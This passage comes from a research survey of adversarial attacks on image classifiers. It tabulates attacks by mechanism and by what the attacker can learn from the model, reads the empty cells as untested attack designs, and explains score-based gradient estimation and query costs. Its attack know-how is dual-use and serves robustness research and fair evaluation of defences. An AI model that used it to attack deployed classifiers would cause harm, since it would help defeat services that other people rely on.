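Neither paper tested inputs that mix attacks from different groups, such as a video with both faint noise and an optimised rectangle. MultiBN could blend two branches, though it was not trained to blend them usefully, while TaFD can use only one set of filters. Neither defence lets its picker abstain when an input fits no group well, an option that models had in the bird-or-bicycle contest. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixtures can defeat networks trained on both component attacks, so training on combinations is the more direct solution.

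Defences that don't group attacks into families also face adaptive attackers, but grouping gives those attackers one more component to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a perceptual attack that reduced their most robust CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy and their most robust ImageNet network to 2.4%. The variation penalty raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 30.8%.

### Does the gain come from grouping?

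Giving different attacks separate parameters seems to help beyond the effect of more varied training, at least when the attacks are very different. MultiBN and the method that averages losses were trained on the same attacks, but MultiBN scored 5.0 to 44.6 points higher against framing. Against salt-and-pepper noise, its score ranged from 6.9 points lower to 4.1 points higher. TaFD with six groups also beat TaFD with one group when both were trained on the same attacks.

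It is less clear that the parameters should be divided by family. Each of MultiBN's attack branches trained on one attack, and nearly all of TaFD's groups probably contained only one, so dividing by family was almost the same as dividing by attack in these experiments. A better test would put several attacks in each branch and compare sensible families with the same number of arbitrary but stable groups. If the arbitrary groups did as well, the benefit would come from separation alone. MultiBN's branch test is the best evidence that the boundaries matter, because the model handled each new attack far better with the branch for its own group. However, the test covers only two new attacks, one of which the researchers designed.

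## Using a taxonomy to find untested cases

A taxonomy that classifies attacks by two criteria can also help researchers find untested attacks, because each empty cell in its table is a combination they may have missed. This works even if robustness to one attack does not carry over to others in the same family.

### Mechanism against access

One such table classifies attacks by their mechanism and by what the attacker can learn from the target model. The attacker may have full access to the target, see its confidence scores, see only its labels, or have only a substitute model on which to prepare the images.

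With scores, an attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing two queries:

slope in direction u ≈ (S(x + ηu) − S(x − ηu)) / 2η

S is the score of a wrong class, u is a random direction and η is a small step. If η is 0.01 and S is 0.21 after a step forwards along u and 0.19 after a step backwards, the slope is (0.21 − 0.19) / 0.02 = 1, so moving forwards helps the attack. Averaging over many directions gives a rough gradient.

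Several cells of the taxonomy had no attacks until recently. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) noted that researchers had not yet successfully extended query attacks to unrestricted examples, and built Latent-HSJA to do so. It starts from the latent code of a face that the model gives the target label, then moves the code towards the victim's face while keeping that label. At the $0.001 per query they quote for the commercial service Clarifai, an attack with 20,000 queries costs about $20.

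*STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) did the same for warping with scores. Its attack separates an image's fine detail from its broad shapes, warps only the detail, and uses the scores to estimate how to improve the warp. It fooled ordinarily trained models nearly 100% of the time in most tests, with at most 1,000 queries.

Score-based attacks that use a diffusion model came last. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (November 2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, adapted six existing score-based attacks to adjust the latent code during denoising. They describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. Their related-work section also covers AdvFlow, which searches the latent space of another kind of generator but keeps an Lp limit, and AdvDiffEdit, which edits images with a diffusion model using only the target model's decisions.

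| Mechanism | Full access | Substitute model | Confidence scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | Gradient search | Empty | Worst of ten random tries | Grid search |
| Flow-field warp | stAdv | ADef (weak) | STBA | Empty |
| Colour | cAdv, ReColorAdv | Natural Color Fool | Empty | Random hue and saturation shifts |
| Texture or style | tAdv | Improved style attack | Empty | Empty |
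| GAN or similar generator | Latent search | Latent search (weak) | AdvFlow, with an Lp limit | Latent-HSJA |
| Diffusion model | AdvDiff | ACA, APA | Chen and colleagues | AdvDiffEdit |

### Reading the empty cells

Each of the five empty cells is only a lead, because someone may have published an attack that this small table leaves out.

The cell for colour attacks with scores is empty because none of the listed colour attacks uses scores. Models that return scores are still vulnerable to recolouring, since an attacker can ignore the scores and use an attack that needs only labels. Scores would probably add little to a hue and saturation shift, which has two numbers to adjust. They could help much more with ReColorAdv, which has thousands, so combining ReColorAdv with scores looks like an overlooked case.

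Rotation with a substitute model is probably uninteresting, because an attacker who can query the target needs only about ten random tries. A substitute might help an attacker who gets a single attempt, but a random rotation already does some damage. The cell for gradient search is already filled, but it is uninteresting too, since Engstrom and colleagues did better by guessing.

Warping attacks look difficult when the attacker sees only the model's labels. Latent-HSJA can start from another person's face, but warping a photograph can't turn it into a picture of someone else. The attacker would first have to find a warp that fools the model, however obvious the distortion, and then reduce it. Texture attacks are difficult for a different reason, which is that tAdv adjusts every pixel and a single query reveals little about so many values.

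None of these five combinations is impossible. A combination is impossible only if its two criteria contradict each other. For example, an image generated from scratch cannot be an indistinguishable perturbation, because there is no original image to perturb.

### Half of a larger table is empty

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, built a table of this kind from 164 attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by four properties:

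- **Queries:** whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image.
- **Feedback:** whether the target returns only a label, the scores of its k most likely classes (top-k), or the scores of all classes.
- **Data quality:** whether the attacker's own data overlaps fully, partly or not at all with the kind of data used to train the target.
- **Data quantity:** whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

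Feedback matters only to attackers who can make queries, so the table has four columns for access and six rows for data, for a total of 24 cells. Twelve are empty. Five of the six top-k cells have no attack, and the sixth has one. All eight cells for attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's are empty, including two of those top-k cells.

Suya and colleagues consider both gaps important in practice. Commercial services often return scores for only a few likely classes, and attackers can easily collect many loosely related images. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier could use ImageNet.

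The gap for loosely related data partly reflects how Suya and colleagues counted attacks. They treated an attack that uses a ready-made substitute model as needing no data, and placed it in the rows for insufficient data. But as they point out, an attacker with plenty of data could train such a model and run the same attack. Existing methods could therefore fill some of the empty cells.

They tested the top-k gap with the Square Attack, which changes random squares of an image and keeps the changes that bring the scores closer to the attacker's goal. The attack normally needs the scores of all classes, so they adapted it to a target that returns only the highest score. They ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries per image.

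The adapted attack did much better than the only earlier top-k attack as the number of queries grew, but it usually did worse than SignFlip, which uses only labels. At a limit of 10,000 queries, though, it seems to have beaten the label-only attacks, succeeding over 30% of the time compared with 20% for the best of them. Attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time at that limit.

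An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the result suggests that top-k attacks were underdeveloped and that adapting a method from the next column was not enough. A later attack, *GSBA^K* (2025), does not fill this gap despite its name, because its K is the number of top predictions that the attacker wants to change.

### Comparisons under equal assumptions

The table also shows when researchers have compared attacks from different cells. The ODS-RGF attack used four substitute models to guide its queries, and its designers reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which had no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four models. Their hybrid attack first used the substitutes to prepare images, then ran the Square Attack only on those that failed to fool the target.

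| Attack | Uses substitute models | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of substitutes and Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF had seemed to halve the number of queries, but that advantage came from the substitute models. Under equal assumptions, it needed more than ten times as many queries as a simple combination of older methods.

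Unequal computing time can mislead in a similar way. Researchers usually run attacks on substitute models for the same number of steps. Over 100 steps, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

The same caution applies to the diffusion attack by Chen and colleagues. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven models to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack prepared on a substitute. The substitute-based attack made no queries, so the comparison does not show which method would win if both could query the target. The diffusion attack also did better on ResNet-50 than a version of Latent-HSJA that had ten times as many queries. But Latent-HSJA receives only labels from the target, so this comparison is also between attacks in different columns.

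Suya and colleagues studied black-box attacks on images in general and defined the attacker's change as bounded, usually with an Lp limit. Their results are good evidence that tables of this kind can expose gaps and unfair comparisons, but the results provide little evidence about unrestricted attacks.

### Building attacks from parts

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, wanted to produce whole sets of attacks instead of publishing them one at a time. They describe an attack as an optimisation problem plus a method for solving it. A typical problem is

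minimise over δ the value of (1/N) Σ l(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) + γ · M(δ), summed over N images

F is the model, δ is the change, and yᵢ is the output that the attacker wants for image xᵢ. The loss l is small when the model gives that output. M measures how noticeable the change is, and γ sets the weight of M. The attacker can replace each part separately. A different yᵢ changes the goal, a larger N makes one change work on many images, and a different M allows other kinds of change.

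The paper lists four kinds of goal, three scopes, four kinds of imperceptibility and three search methods. These give 144 combinations, but not all of them are useful as separate attacks, because some options overlap and some combinations may produce almost the same images.

Assion and colleagues tried two substitutions in an earlier attack on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The original attack used faint noise to make pedestrians disappear from the model's output. They first changed the goal, so that the noise enlarged the pedestrians in the output instead. They then kept the original goal but replaced the noise with a flow field and the limit on the noise with a smoothness penalty, as in the attack by Xiao and colleagues.

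Both substitutions produced working examples, but the paper shows each on a single image and gives no success rates. The parts are also not fully independent. In the second substitution, changing M meant changing xᵢ + δ as well, because a flow field cannot be added to an image the way noise can.

### Untried designs with diffusion models

Alotaibi and Ahmed used their survey's grid of diffusion roles and attacker knowledge to look for designs that nobody had published. Their open questions fall into three groups:

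- **Testing defences:** Researchers had not tested several diffusion-based defences for text and multimodal models with attacks that compute gradients through the defence, as they had done for image defences.
- **Designing generators:** Some methods that work for images had no counterpart for text, and nobody had combined certain newer text generators with an explicit attack objective.
- **Evaluating attacks:** Few studies had measured how well these attacks work against leading commercial models, against the filters that companies deploy, or over conversations of several turns.

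They consider the tests of defences the most practical next step, because the defences are public, the method is known and the result would be clear whether a defence held or failed.

The survey's catalogue contains only four diffusion attacks on text, so most cells in any grid for text must be empty. These empty cells are therefore weak evidence about which designs are promising. The taxonomy also might not fit future papers. As the survey acknowledges, it fits the existing ones by construction, because the researchers developed it while building the catalogue.

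### Who benefits?

Researchers have mainly used the empty cells to develop new attacks. Na and colleagues, Liu, Lam and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues each identified a combination that earlier work had handled badly or not at all, and published an attack that filled it. These attacks can also help defenders test their models. The clearest benefit for testing, though, is the fairer comparison by Suya and colleagues, which came from filled cells.

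Defenders also seem to learn more from filled cells. Three defences address the whole column of attacks that use confidence scores: *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). In principle, a defence that makes scores less useful could hinder noise, warps and diffusion attacks. However, *Dashed Line Defense* defines attacks as limited changes to an original image, so its protection against the attack by Chen and colleagues would need a separate test. An attacker could also ignore the scores and use a label-only attack.

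The importance of this column depends on what real services return. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* focuses on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger. Khine and colleagues consider these attacks often impractical because commercial services typically return only labels. Suya and colleagues report that many services return top-k scores, which neither score-based nor label-only attacks are designed to use.

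Engstrom and colleagues used a comparison within one row to help design a defence. They trained their networks on the worst of ten random versions of each image, rather than searching with gradients. At test time, the network labelled several randomly transformed copies of an image, and the most common label became the prediction. On ImageNet, their best model was 56% accurate under the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a network trained on random rotations and shifts alone.

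### Which gaps deserve attention?

Gilmer and colleagues wanted security research to start from realistic examples, but they did not expect every point in their space of rules to have a realistic example. By that standard, an empty cell in a taxonomy is not in itself a reason to test that case.

Kang and colleagues argue that defences should also be tested against attacks their designers did not know about, because attackers adapt. They cite online advertisers, who alter their advertisements to get past blockers trained on earlier ones.

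The two positions are compatible, because a realistic attacker can use an unfamiliar method, and Gilmer and colleagues also want researchers to consider hypothetical future threats, preferably ones based on real situations. The top-k column meets both requirements, since real services return top-k scores and researchers have barely studied attacks that use them. Label-only warping is a weaker candidate. Many services return only labels, but attackers who can recolour a picture or edit it with a generative model have little reason to limit themselves to warping.
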